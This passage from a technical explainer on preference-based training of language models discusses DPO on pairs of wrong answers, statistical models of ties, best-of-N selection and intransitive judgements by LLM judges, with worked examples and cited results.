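The researchers then trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on 4,000 pairs of wrong answers at a time. They took the preferences from GPT-4o or, for comparison, from the measure of wrongness itself. They also trained it on pairs of a right answer over a wrong one, except for biographies, which have no single right answer. (For accuracy, they counted a biography as right if its score was above 0.9.) The table shows the percentage of right answers when all three models had supplied the pairs:

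| Task | Before training | Wrong-only pairs, GPT-4o's widest 10% | Wrong-only pairs, labels from the measure | Right-over-wrong pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge Crosswords | 55.5 | 56.5 | 58.1 | 78.7 |
| Biographies | 2.7 | 12.9 | 8.6 | – |
| COM² | 66.9 | 67.7 | 69.7 | 71.1 |
| Shortest paths | 14.2 | 30.3 | 22.6 | 26.8 |

The model therefore gave more correct answers on all four tasks after training only on wrong ones. The 7.0% gain reported in the paper is the average percentage-point increase in the third column, and nearly all of it comes from biographies and shortest paths. Across all eight versions of training on only wrong answers, the average gain was 4.5 points. The remaining wrong answers also became less wrong, and the model's confidence usually matched its accuracy better.

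Pairs that ranked a right answer above a wrong one usually helped more than pairs of wrong answers. On Knowledge Crosswords, they added 23 points, compared with 7 for the best wrong-only version. The shortest-path task was an exception, but its test set had only about 38 questions, so a difference of 3.5 points means little.

Yao and colleagues found no significant correlation between label accuracy and the gain in right answers. Training on the pairs that GPT-4o scored furthest apart gave a larger average gain than training on labels taken from the measure itself, which were perfect by definition. One possible reason is that GPT-4o's filtered pairs differed more in quality. Another is that much of the gain had little to do with which answer was labelled better.

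The gains also depended on the task and the training method. On two related tasks not used in training, accuracy rose by an average of 0.2 points. On medical exam questions and college science problems, where the researchers had no measure of wrongness, accuracy stayed about the same or fell. On the shortest-path task, they tried four alternatives to DPO. One collapsed in all six set-ups, another collapsed in four, and the other two left the model worse than before training.

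### Why partial credit can help

A real network writes an answer piece by piece rather than storing a separate weight for each reply, and a wrong answer can share most of its pieces with the right one. The working behind 398 splits 24 into 20 and 4 and correctly finds that 17 times 20 is 340. Making this answer more likely makes both the correct steps and the mistake more likely. The correct steps lead to 408 if the model then gets 17 times 4 right.

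A small calculation shows how these effects compete. Suppose that a model multiplies with probability *a* and otherwise adds, and that when it multiplies it avoids the slip with probability *b*. Then

$$\pi(408)=ab,\qquad \pi(398)=a(1-b),\qquad \pi(41)=1-a$$

Suppose a preference pair for 17 × 24, which is 408, ranks 398 (multiplication with a slip) over 41 (addition). A DPO step on this pair raises the log-odds of multiplying. For each unit of that increase, it lowers the log-odds of avoiding the slip by *b*, the model's current chance of avoiding the slip when it multiplies. If *b* is 0.6 and the model multiplies only 30% of the time, a one-unit step raises the chance of multiplying to 54% and lowers *b* to 0.45, so the chance of 408 rises from 18% to 24%. If the model already multiplies 90% of the time, it has little left to learn about the method, and the same step lowers the chance of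 408 from 54% to 43%. Partial credit therefore helps while the model still needs to learn something the chosen answer does better, and can do harm after that.

Geng and colleagues demonstrated a related danger by counting bold section headings. They took a model that averaged 5.9 headings per answer and trained it to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two. Afterwards it averaged 81. Reversing the preference lowered the average to 1.1, and training on pairs in which both answers had three headings left it at 6.1. The model had learned the direction of the difference, but the pairs contained no information about where to stop. Similarly, someone who saw only that 398 beats 41 might conclude that larger numbers are better, which is true only up to the correct answer, 408.

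The same paper's main claim is that a model can learn from answers weaker than its own, provided that one answer in each pair is better than the other. Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model, was trained to prefer the answers of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to those of a 1-billion-parameter one. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of math problems, rose from 76.0% to 81.5%, although the larger Llama model scored only 75.7%. Training it to imitate the larger Llama model's answers made it worse. However, a model that is right three times out of four supplies many right answers, so this experiment does not test pairs in which both answers are wrong.

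The paper's mathematical proof has a similar limit. It concerns a simple classifier that sorts points into two classes and learns to prefer a better teacher's labels to a worse teacher's. Where the teachers agree, their labels cancel. Where they disagree, each step moves the classifier towards the better teacher's label, and over many points this moves it partly towards the truth. The teachers' errors also push the classifier in other directions, but with many dimensions these are nearly at right angles to its own errors and do little damage if training stops in time. Teachers who are right on 67% and 60% of points can therefore improve a classifier that is right on 80%. But with only two classes, two wrong labels are always identical, so they cancel. All the learning comes from points where one teacher is right and the other is wrong, and the theorem does not cover a preference between two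 different wrong answers, such as 398 over 41.

### A test of all four combinations

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the closest later test in *Decomposing the Delta*. They paired a 4-billion-parameter model's answers to 3,500 mathematics problems so that the chosen and rejected answers were each either right or wrong. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model, which had scored about 71.1% on mathematics, on each of the four combinations separately. Right-over-wrong pairs raised its score to 73.0% and wrong-over-wrong pairs to 71.9%. The other two combinations fell in between, even the one in which a wrong answer was chosen over a right one.

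Wrong-over-wrong training therefore helped again, though by less than one percentage point. This gain is hard to attribute to a preference for less wrong answers, because training the model to prefer wrong answers to right ones helped at least as much. Lee and colleagues conclude that much of what the model learns is about the quality of the reasoning rather than the final answer. In a separate experiment, they had an LLM judge rate how well each step followed from the one before. Training on the 5,000 pairs with the widest gaps in such ratings worked about as well as training on all 16,500.

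This explanation suits wrong-over-wrong pairs better than wrong-over-right ones, since reasoning that leads to a wrong answer should usually be worse than reasoning that leads to a right one. Some of the gain may come simply from training on worked solutions, whichever is labelled better. In a different setting, Geng and colleagues found that it did matter which answer was preferred. Training a model to prefer its own answers to a weaker model's raised its average score over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.3, while training it on the reverse preference lowered the score to 63.2. These effects are also small. An experiment using only pairs of wrong answers, with the same pairs in the judge's order, in reverse order and in random order, would better show whether the order matters.

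### A label for pairs with no acceptable answer

A simpler way to handle a pair like 398 and 41 is to let the judge reject both. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, collected human comparisons for HelpSteer2, one of the datasets used in the tests of offsets above. Annotators could choose one of six degrees of preference, from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other, with no option for a tie. They could also mark "Neither response is valid", which the dataset coded as −100.

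The guidelines illustrate the both-bad verdict with a question about the time in Singapore when it is 1 pm in San Francisco. One response gives 8 pm and the other 10 pm. The right answer is 4 or 5 am the next day, depending on daylight saving time. The second response is two hours closer, but the annotator is supposed to reject both. The guidelines reserve this verdict for egregious failures, so annotators still give an ordinary preference when both answers have less serious flaws.

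The researchers excluded the −100 annotations before training. Each pair went to three to five annotators, and fewer than 10% of pairs ended up with fewer than three useful annotations. That figure also reflects skipped tasks, so it doesn't measure how often annotators rejected both responses. The researchers then removed 10% of pairs because the annotators disagreed too widely, and a further 22% because their average preference rounded to zero. This left 7,118 pairs, 6,766 for training and 352 for validation.

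Excluding the −100 annotations avoids teaching the reward model an arbitrary preference between two bad answers, but it also discards the only annotations in this set of comparisons that mark an answer as unacceptable. Nor does it remove every pair of bad answers, because a pair could stay in the data with an ordinary label if one of five annotators rejected both responses and the other four ranked them.

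The degrees of preference keep a little information about correctness. Under the guidelines, "slightly better" means that the responses do not differ in correctness, and "much better" applies when one is correct and the other is not. Multiplying each pair's penalty in the loss by 1, 2 or 3 according to the degree raised accuracy on RewardBench, a test of reward models, from 91.5% to 92.7%. This gives less weight to pairs that do not differ in correctness, but the reward model still gets no information about whether both answers in such a pair are right or both are wrong.

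### The best of sixteen wrong answers

The same problem arises after training, when a developer uses a reward model for best-of-N. Suppose that each answer to a question has a 0.02 chance of being correct, independently of the others. The chance that all 16 samples are wrong is

$$0.98^{16}\approx 0.72$$

In these cases best-of-16 still returns an answer, because one of the 16 always has the highest score. A perfect reward model would return a right answer the other 28% of the time, much better than 2%, but the user couldn't tell the two situations apart from the procedure alone. It would take 35 samples to make at least one right answer more likely than not, and 149 to bring the chance of having none below 5%.

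If 0.02 is an average over many questions, 72% is a minimum. Suppose the model has a 0.2 chance of a correct answer on one question in ten and no chance on the rest. Its average is still 0.02, but all 16 answers are wrong on about 90% of questions, and further sampling hardly helps.

The winner's lead over the other samples doesn't show whether the winner is correct. If the scores of wrong answers follow a normal distribution, the highest of 16 will on average be about 1.8 standard deviations above their mean, so we should expect a winner that scores well above the mean even when every answer is wrong. The size of the score doesn't show correctness either, because Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero. For example, the best model that Wang and colleagues trained gave scores from −33.5 to 2.65 on RewardBench.

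Developers sometimes make new training data from such samples by labeling the highest-scoring answer as chosen and the lowest-scoring as rejected. On the question with a 0.02 chance of success, at least 72% of these pairs would consist of two wrong answers.

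## What does a tie mean, and do models with ties recover it?

A tie shows that neither answer seemed better to the judge, but not whether both were right, both were wrong, or the judge couldn't tell. The two standard models that allow ties don't recover the reason either, because they compute the chance of a tie only from the gap between the two answers' scores. They can improve the estimates of these gaps, and they let developers train on near-equal pairs without the damage such pairs do in ordinary DPO.

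### Four reasons for a tie

A judge may call a tie for any of these reasons:

- Both answers are right. Two replies give 408 as the product of 17 and 24, with equally clear working.
- Both answers are wrong. The judge finds 398 and 41 equally useless.
- The judge sees no difference. Two computer programs look alike, and the judge overlooks a bug in one of them.
- The judge sees a difference but can't tell which answer is right. One reply recommends 5 mg of a drug and the other 50 mg, and the judge knows nothing about the drug.

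These reasons overlap. Two programs that look alike may both work, both fail, or form a discriminative pair, in which exactly one works. A plain "tie" label is the same in all three cases.

*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) gives examples from Anthropic-HH, where people had to choose a winner. The replies are scored by ten reward models that another team trained on those choices. When a user asks for help with a running routine, one reply asks what kind of running the user wants and the other what kind of program. The average gap between their scores is 0.0027, and the replies seem interchangeable. When a user asks about the themes of *Oliver Twist*, one reply lists several, such as the temptations of London, and the other talks about homelessness and poverty. The average gap is zero, but these replies plainly differ, and a teacher might well mark one higher.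 The ten gaps have a standard deviation of 0.36, so the reward models probably differed on which reply scored higher.

Knowing how hard a question is helps to interpret a tie. If a model answers correctly with probability *p*, two independent samples are both right with probability *p*² and both wrong with probability (1 − *p*)². At *p* = 0.9, pairs of right answers outnumber pairs of wrong ones by 81 to 1, and at *p* = 0.1 the ratio is reversed. If the judge is as likely to call a tie when both answers are right as when both are wrong, the same odds apply to the ties. But these odds come from what we already knew about the question, and the tie doesn't change them.

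### Forcing, splitting and dropping ties

Suppose 100 judges compare answers A and B, and 50 prefer A, 20 prefer B and 30 call a tie. The Bradley-Terry model has no outcome for a tie, so developers have to remove or recode the 30 ties.

Researchers can forbid ties when they collect the data. If the 30 undecided judges then choose at random, A wins by about 65 to 35, and the fitted gap is log(65/35), or 0.62. But if A has the neater layout and all 30 choose it for that reason, A wins by 80 to 20 and the gap rises to 1.39.

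Developers can also allow ties and count a tie as half a win for each answer. This again gives 65 to 35 and a gap of 0.62, without the extra noise or bias of forced choices.

Dropping the ties leaves 50 to 20 and a gap of 0.92. The gap would be the same if 5 judges had preferred A, 2 had preferred B and 93 had called a tie. Dropping ties is common in DPO. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, quote the developers of Llama 3, who discarded pairs of similar responses. HelpSteer2-Preference also lost 22% of its pairs because their average preference rounded to zero, which makes them ties of a sort.

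### The Rao-Kupper and Davidson models

Two extensions of the Bradley-Terry model give ties a probability of their own. P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper proposed theirs in 1967. They assumed that a judge calls a tie when the perceived difference between two items is smaller than some amount η, which we can call the tie margin. The perceived difference is the gap between the scores plus random noise, so A wins with probability σ(s_A − s_B − η). With θ = e^η, the model becomes

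$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A}+\theta e^{s_B}},\qquad P(\text{tie})=\frac{(\theta^2-1)\,e^{s_A}e^{s_B}}{(e^{s_A}+\theta e^{s_B})(\theta e^{s_A}+e^{s_B})}$$

The parameter θ is at least 1, and a larger θ means a less sensitive judge and more ties. At θ = 1 there are no ties, and the model reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

Roger Davidson's model of 1970 starts from Luce's axiom. He wanted the odds of a win for A against a win for B to stay at e^(s_A) to e^(s_B), which the Rao-Kupper model does not ensure. He also made the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning. In the notation of Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, this gives

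$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A}+e^{s_B}+\nu\sqrt{e^{s_A}e^{s_B}}},\qquad P(\text{tie})=\frac{\nu\sqrt{e^{s_A}e^{s_B}}}{e^{s_A}+e^{s_B}+\nu\sqrt{e^{s_A}e^{s_B}}}$$

Here ν says how common ties are. Between answers with equal scores, a tie is ν times as likely as a win for A, and at ν = 0 there are no ties. (Chen and colleagues write 2ν where this formula has ν, so their parameter is half as large.)

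Both models can reproduce the 50, 30 and 20 verdicts exactly, but they imply different gaps:

| Treatment of the 30 ties | Gap between A and B |
|---|---|
| Forced choices, made at random | about 0.62 |
| Half a win each | 0.62 |
| Rao-Kupper model, θ = 2 | 0.69 |
| Dropped | 0.92 |
| Davidson model, ν = 0.95 | 0.92 |

The last two agree because, in Davidson's model, the ratio of wins to losses depends only on the scores. Dropping ties wastes data but does not distort the gaps between scores if judges behave as Davidson assumed, whereas it exaggerates the gaps if they behave as Rao and Kupper assumed.

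Liu and colleagues worked out what forced choices do under the Rao-Kupper model. If judges who would have called a tie choose at random, and the true gap is d, then Bradley-Terry training with unlimited data gives

$$\hat d = d+\log\frac{2\theta+(1+\theta^2)e^{-d}}{1+\theta^2+2\theta e^{-d}}$$

The added term always has the opposite sign to d, so the fitted gap is too small. With θ = 2, a true gap of 0.69 shrinks to 0.62. The gap shrinks by at most log((1 + θ²)/2θ), which is 0.22 for θ = 2 and 0.96 for θ = 5. In a simulation with a known reward function, a reward model trained with the Rao-Kupper formula estimated gaps more accurately than a Bradley-Terry one, but only by 0.02 to 0.04 on average.

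### Equal scores, right or wrong

Suppose now that two answers have the same score, and let θ be 2 in the Rao-Kupper model and ν be 1 in Davidson's. The common factor e^s cancels, which leaves

$$\text{Rao-Kupper:}\quad P(\text{win})=\frac{1}{1+2}=\frac13,\qquad P(\text{tie})=\frac{2^2-1}{(1+2)(2+1)}=\frac13$$

$$\text{Davidson:}\quad P(\text{win})=P(\text{tie})=\frac{1}{1+1+1}=\frac13$$

A win for A, a win for B and a tie each have a chance of one third.

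When two replies have the same score, the chance of a tie doesn't depend on what that score is. Suppose that two replies giving 408 both score 3, and two replies giving 41 both score −5. Either model gives both pairs a one-third chance of a tie. When the scores differ, only the gap between them matters. With a gap of 1, the chance of a tie falls to 0.27 in the Rao-Kupper model and 0.31 in Davidson's, whether the answers are right or wrong. Adding a constant to the scores of all the answers to a prompt changes none of these chances, just as in the Bradley-Terry model.

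One could let θ or ν vary from prompt to prompt. Judges may well call ties more readily when both answers are bad, in which case a high rate of ties would be a warning sign. But researchers would first have to confirm this habit using answers already known to be right or wrong, because judges with the opposite habit would produce just as many ties between good answers. Giving judges a separate "both bad" option would identify these cases more directly.

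### Ties on leaderboards

Ameli and colleagues analysed 1,374,996 Chatbot Arena votes on 129 systems, and 20.4% were ties. They describe an established ranking method that counts a tie as half a win for each system. Two systems that tie in every vote therefore get equal scores, whether they both solve every problem or both fail every time.

Some of this ambiguity would remain even if the judge always knew which answers were right. Suppose the judge picks the right answer when exactly one is right and otherwise calls a tie. System A answers 90% of questions correctly and system B 60%, and their mistakes are independent. A wins 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% of the votes, B wins 0.6 × 0.1 = 6%, and the other 58% are ties. The votes would have the same split if A were right only 40% of the time and B 10%, because A would win 0.4 × 0.9 = 36% and B would win 0.1 × 0.6 = 6%.

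Comparisons with a third system would usually show which case holds if all mistakes were independent. But in practice, some questions are easy for every system and others are too hard for all of them. This judge always declares a tie on both kinds, so the votes don't show how many there are of each.

The Arena data also suggest that the frequency of ties depends on more than the score gap. Ameli and colleagues compared each pair's actual number of ties with the number a fitted model predicted. With a single tie parameter for all pairs, the typical error, weighted toward pairs that met often, was 103.5 ties for the Rao-Kupper model and 109.8 for Davidson's. When they let the tie parameter vary between pairs, building it from 20 numbers per system, the errors fell to 16.8 and 17.2.

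Part of that improvement was overfitting. When the researchers fitted the Rao-Kupper models to 90% of the data and tested them on the rest, the error was 67.4 with a single parameter, 32.1 with 10 numbers per system and 66.4 with 20. The version with 10 was still clearly better than the original. It captures which pairs of systems tie often, but not why. Two strong systems may tie because both succeed, and two weak ones because both fail, and the fitted numbers would not distinguish these cases.

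The treatment of ties matters less for ranking. Ameli and colleagues compared 30 variants of the three models and found that their rankings were highly correlated. The top positions were stable, while lower ones varied more.

### Adding ties to DPO

Chen and colleagues replaced the Bradley-Terry formula in DPO with each of the two models. If h is again the implied gap between the scores of two answers y₁ and y₂, a training step on a tied pair under the Rao-Kupper model changes the language model in the direction

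$$\beta\,\bigl[\sigma(\eta-h)-\sigma(\eta+h)\bigr]\bigl(\nabla\log\pi(y_1\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_2\mid x)\bigr)$$

The expression in square brackets is 0 when h is 0, and otherwise it pulls h back towards 0. Since h starts at 0, a tie between 398 and 41 has no effect at first, whereas a forced choice of 398 would immediately favour that answer. Once training on other pairs has moved h away from 0, the tie pulls the two answers back towards their probability ratio in the starting model. If that model wrote 398 three times as often as 41, the tie favours keeping that ratio. A tie between two right answers works the same way, so the loss does not reward right answers or penalise wrong ones.

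Chen and colleagues constructed the ties themselves in their translation and summarisation experiments. For translation, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote 32 versions of each sentence, and an automatic metric called BLEURT scored them against a reference translation. The two versions with the most different scores became a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores became a tied pair. For summaries of Reddit posts, people had already picked a winner in every pair. The researchers trained an ordinary DPO model on these choices, then relabelled the pair with the smallest gap in implied reward for each post as a tie.

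Ordinary DPO did worse when its training data also included the tied pairs, with the slightly better-scoring answer labeled as the winner. The two tie-aware versions, trained on the same pairs, produced translations about as good as those from ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs alone, and they stayed closer to the starting model.

The clearest improvement was in recognising ties. Chen and colleagues used the trained models' implied gaps to classify new pairs of Chinese-to-English translations as clear or tied. The table shows the percentage classified correctly under the Rao-Kupper formula, with β at 0.1:

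| Training | Clear pairs | Tied pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO, clear pairs only | 87.1 | 33.1 | 60.1 |
| Ordinary DPO, clear and tied pairs | 72.0 | 62.1 | 67.0 |
| Rao-Kupper DPO, clear and tied pairs | 74.5 | 71.7 | 73.1 |

Ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs learned strong preferences between nearly equal translations. Its implied gaps on tied pairs had a standard deviation of 13.2, compared with 1.3 for the Rao-Kupper version.

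A tied pair in this study could be two excellent translations or two poor ones, because the researchers selected ties by the difference between BLEURT scores. The scores themselves would have given some indication of which, but the researchers didn't use them in training.

### Ties labelled by language models

Liu and colleagues wanted human data with ties but found it scarce and expensive to collect, so they asked two language models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2 72B, whether the two responses in each Anthropic-HH pair were equally good. Llama labelled 847 pairs as ties and Qwen 3,553, out of more than 160,000. The number of ties therefore depended heavily on the labeller. The question was also ambiguous when both responses were bad, because it was unclear whether they should count as "equally good".

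With so few ties, training on the whole dataset would have shown little effect, so the researchers used smaller sets with varying shares of tied pairs. As the share of ties rose, a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with the Rao-Kupper loss won more often against one trained with ordinary DPO, and its win rate was well above 50% when all the pairs were ties.

That last result is weaker evidence than it looks. With only tied pairs, h starts at 0, so every training step is zero and the Rao-Kupper model should not change. The experiment therefore compares the starting model with one that ordinary DPO has trained to prefer one of two similar responses. The result suggests that forcing a choice on ties does harm, but it can't show that a model learns anything useful from them.

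The same two language models judged these contests, and they could answer "Neither" or "Both" instead of picking a winner. These answers might have distinguished ties between bad responses from ties between good ones, but Liu and colleagues calculated the win rates from only the contests with a winner.

They also tried to correct for forced choices in the original Anthropic-HH data by solving their formula for the true gap during training. A 160-million-parameter model's accuracy on held-out pairs rose from 53.3% with ordinary DPO to 60.4% with θ = 5. A 2.8-billion-parameter model trained this way won 56% of decided contests against ordinary DPO with Llama as the judge and 54% with Qwen. None of these experiments used ties from human judges.

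### Graded labels

Instead of offering a tie, developers can ask how much better one answer is, as in HelpSteer2-Preference. Wang and colleagues improved on the weighted loss described earlier by combining Bradley-Terry training with regression, which trains a reward model to predict ratings of single answers. The combined model scored 94.1% on RewardBench, compared with 92.7% for the weighted loss, and ranked first among more than 140 reward models on 1 October 2024. Some of the 1.4-point gain may come from information that pairs don't contain, since the ratings are not comparisons.

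Grades can correct some of the distortion that comes from counting every preference equally. In an earlier example, 90 judges slightly preferred a confident answer and 10 rejected it as dangerously false, which gave it a lead of 2.2. If each verdict entered the loss separately, with a weight of 1 for "slightly better" and 3 for "much better", the balance would be 90 to 30 and the lead would fall to 1.1. The dangerous answer would still win. (Wang and colleagues averaged the annotators' preferences for each pair first, so their weights change the balance between pairs instead.)

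A grade may also contain information about correctness that the training does not use. Under the HelpSteer2-Preference guidelines, a judge who reserved "much better" for pairs with exactly one correct response would in effect be marking the chosen response as correct. The weighted loss responds to this grade by more strongly favoring a wider gap between the two responses' scores, but both scores can still fall anywhere on the scale.

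One could model the grades directly by giving the Rao-Kupper model a second, larger margin beyond which a judge says "much better". The chance of each grade would still depend only on the gap between the scores.

### Questions with several right answers

The tests described so far measure whether a model can predict ties. The Ties part of *RewardBench 2* is based on correctness instead. Its 102 questions, written by hand with some help from AI models, each have several right answers. For example, a question about naming a colour of the rainbow has seven right answers and any number of wrong ones. A reward model trained on forced choices might have learned a strong preference for red over green, although both are correct.

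The score combines two conditions. Every right answer must outscore every wrong one, and the gap between the lowest right answer and the highest wrong one must be larger than the spread among the right answers. Ai2, which built the benchmark, explains that the second condition favours models that separate right from wrong more strongly than they separate equally valid answers. If the right answers, red and green, score 4.0 and 2.2 and the wrong answer, brown, scores 2.0, the first condition holds but the second fails, because green leads brown by only 0.2 while red and green are 1.8 apart.

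These are some of the results published with the benchmark in 2025:

| Model | Type | Average over all six parts | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMUnit, Llama 3.1 70B | LLM judge | 80.5 | 90.6 |
| Databricks PGRM | Reward model | 80.0 | 88.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | LLM judge | 76.5 | 83.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | Reward model | 84.1 | 81.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | LLM judge | 79.5 | 81.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 4B | Reward model | 75.5 | 67.4 |
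| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | LLM judge | 75.4 | 67.2 |

The model with the best average, Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model, scored well below the leader on Ties. Because the Ties score is a weighted combination, a score of 90.6 does not mean a model met both conditions on 90.6% of questions.

A reward model can do well here without any ties in its training data. The Ai2 team trained ordinary Bradley-Terry reward models on two sets of pairs in which every pair had a winner. The best models built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 62.4 with one set, 56.0 with the other and 87.6 with both. The best built on Tulu 3 8B SFT scored 56.1, 57.5 and 60.6. More varied comparisons therefore helped the Qwen models far more than the Tulu models.

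As noted earlier, even a perfect result would not supply a fixed threshold. Suppose, for example, that a reward model gives these scores:

| Question | Right answers | Best-scoring wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Name a colour of the rainbow | red 4.0, green 3.6 | brown 2.0 |
| Name a prime number below 10 | 7 at −6.0, 5 at −6.3 | 9 at −8.0 |

Both questions meet both conditions. On the first, the right answers score at least 1.6 above the wrong ones and are 0.4 apart. On the second, they score at least 1.7 above the wrong ones and are 0.3 apart. But brown would also pass any threshold low enough for 7 and 5 to pass. Every question has several right answers, so this part of the benchmark doesn't test how a reward model scores a set of answers that are all wrong.

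## What if preferences run in a circle?

Judges can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. No set of scores can match this cycle, so the Bradley-Terry model gives all three answers the same score, as if judges had no preference among them. LLM judges produce some cycles, mostly among answers of similar quality. Newer preference models can represent cycles, but they learn from the same comparisons and can still prefer one wrong answer to another.

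### Why a single score rules out cycles

In the Bradley-Terry model, A has a better than even chance against B only if A has the higher score. A cycle would need A to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A, which is impossible. The gaps around the circle always add up to zero:

$$(s_A-s_B)+(s_B-s_C)+(s_C-s_A)=0$$

Suppose each of three answers beats the next in the circle with probability 0.8. The odds are then 4 to 1, so each gap should be log 4, or about 1.39, and the three gaps should add up to about 4.16.

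To find the best compromise, let d be the gap between an answer and the one it usually beats. The average loss on that pair is

$$-0.8\log\sigma(d)-0.2\log\sigma(-d)=\log(1+e^{-d})+0.2\,d$$

If judges compare all three pairs equally often, the 0.2d terms cancel because the gaps add up to zero. The remaining term is a curve that bends upwards, so its total is lowest when the three gaps are equal, which means they are all zero. The best fit therefore gives all three answers the same score and predicts 0.5 for every pair, with a loss of log 2 (0.693). A model that could predict 0.8 for each pair would have a loss of 0.500.

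The strength of the preferences doesn't affect this fit. If each answer beat the next 99% of the time, the scores would still be equal and the loss still 0.693, although predicting 99% for each preference would give a loss of 0.056. Someone who saw only the scores couldn't tell this cycle from three answers that judges like equally.

If judges never compare A with C, the scores fit the other two pairs perfectly. The model then predicts that A beats C with odds of 16 to 1, or 94% of the time, although judges would choose A only 20% of the time. Ordinary training data are closer to this case. When each answer appears in only one comparison, the data cannot reveal a cycle among particular answers.

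A cycle in the recorded verdicts isn't enough to refute the Bradley-Terry model, because it can arise by chance. Suppose 408, 398 and 41 again have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and a different judge compares each pair. The chance that 408 beats 398, 398 beats 41 and 41 beats 408 is 0.73 × 0.73 × 0.12, or about 0.06, and the opposite cycle has exactly the same chance. About 13% of such sets of three verdicts would therefore form a cycle, and 25% would if the scores were equal. In the example with chances of 0.8, one cycle has a chance of 0.51 and the opposite cycle 0.01. Only repeated comparisons of the same answers can show that the preferences themselves run in a circle.

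### Where cycles come from

Cycles can arise even if every judge is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described the problem for elections in the eighteenth century. Suppose that three judges rank three correct replies to 17 times 24:

| Judge | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone in a hurry | 408 alone | 408 with a quick check | 408 with full working |
| Someone who distrusts calculators | 408 with a quick check | 408 with full working | 408 alone |
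| A pupil learning to multiply | 408 with full working | 408 alone | 408 with a quick check |

Two of the three prefer the bare answer to the one with a check, two prefer the check to the full working, and two prefer the full working to the bare answer.

Preferences can run in a circle even if the judges don't have complete rankings. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) give an example with three equally large groups of people. One group always prefers answer A to B, another prefers B to C, and the third prefers C to A. Each group chooses at random when comparing the other pairs. Across all three groups, A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, each with a probability of two thirds.

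*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model can represent the majority's preferences if and only if they contain no Condorcet cycle. It also proves that if three or more labelers rank the answers at random, the chance of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of answers grows. The proof also covers cases where some rankings are more likely than others.

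In the simplest case, three labelers rank three answers at random, and 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings (1 in 18) produce a cycle. Thirty answers can be split into ten separate sets of three, which gives at least a 43% chance of at least one cycle. With three hundred answers, the chance is more than 99%. But any particular set of three still has only a 1 in 18 chance, and real labelers agree more often than they would by chance when answers clearly differ in quality. So we can't infer from the theorem how often cycles occur in actual preference data.

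A single judge can also produce a cycle by using different criteria for different pairs. The psychologist Amos Tversky described this kind of choice in 1969. Suppose three replies to 17 times 24 are 408 with no working, 404 with brief working, and 400 with full working. When two numbers differ by less than 5, the judge picks the reply with fuller working, without multiplying. When they differ by more, the judge multiplies and picks the closer one. This judge chooses 404 over 408, 400 over 404, and 408 over 400. According to Munos and colleagues, researchers have long debated whether individual people have intransitive preferences.

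### What a cycle shows about correctness

Correctness alone can't produce a cycle. It sorts answers into two levels, with right answers above wrong ones, so a judge who went only by correctness could never keep moving to a better answer and end up back at the first. Every cycle must therefore contain at least one comparison that the judge decided by something else or got wrong.

If all three answers are right, or all three are wrong, something other than correctness decided every comparison, as in the Condorcet example. If some are right and some are wrong, two of the three pairs are discriminative, and the judge must have chosen the wrong answer in one of them, as the judge in the Tversky example did by choosing 404 over 408. The pattern of preferences is the same in both cases, so one has to know which answers are right to tell them apart.

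Nor does a high rate of cycles mean that a judge is bad at recognising right answers. Consider a judge who always picks the right answer from a discriminative pair and otherwise tosses a coin. Three answers of mixed correctness never give this judge a cycle, while three that are all right or all wrong do so a quarter of the time. If a model answers a question correctly with probability *p*, the share of cycles among three independent answers is

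$$\tfrac14\left(p^3+(1-p)^3\right)$$

On a hard question with *p* = 0.02, this is 24%, almost as high as for someone who chooses entirely at random. On a question with *p* = 0.5, it is 6%. The judge makes no mistakes about correctness on either question.

A judge who always picks the longer answer never produces a cycle, because length puts all the answers in one order. Such a judge would be consistent but could be wrong on every discriminative pair.

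### How often LLM judges produce cycles

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) measured intransitive verdicts on AlpacaEval, a set of varied instructions for chatbots. The researchers used GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges and took answers from three systems at a time. Each judge saw each pair of answers twice in each order, and the researchers averaged the probabilities it gave to each answer.

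With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, 4.0% to 8.5% of instructions produced intransitive preferences, and the rate was highest for three systems of similar strength. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was between 20.9% and 22.9% for every set of systems, which would be close to the 25% expected from random choices if these were all strict cycles. GPT-3.5-Turbo was responding largely to position. On more than 96% of instructions, at least one of its three verdicts changed when the answers swapped places.

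GPT-4-Turbo, the stronger judge, produced some intransitive preferences even on instructions where swapping the answers changed none of its verdicts, so position bias explains only part of the problem. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced its position bias but produced more intransitive preferences, and letting it declare ties increased both. A checklist of criteria helped slightly.

When Xu and colleagues compared 20 systems by their overall win rates, which average over instructions, they found no cycles. The win rates still departed from the Bradley-Terry formula. GPT-4-Turbo's answers won 50% of the time against GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o's won 68% against Claude 3 Opus's. Under the formula, GPT-4-Turbo's should also have won 68% against Claude 3 Opus's, but they won 72%. When every system is compared with a single baseline, such departures can make the ranking depend on the choice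 of baseline. Only 20% of systems kept the same rank across all 20 possible baselines.

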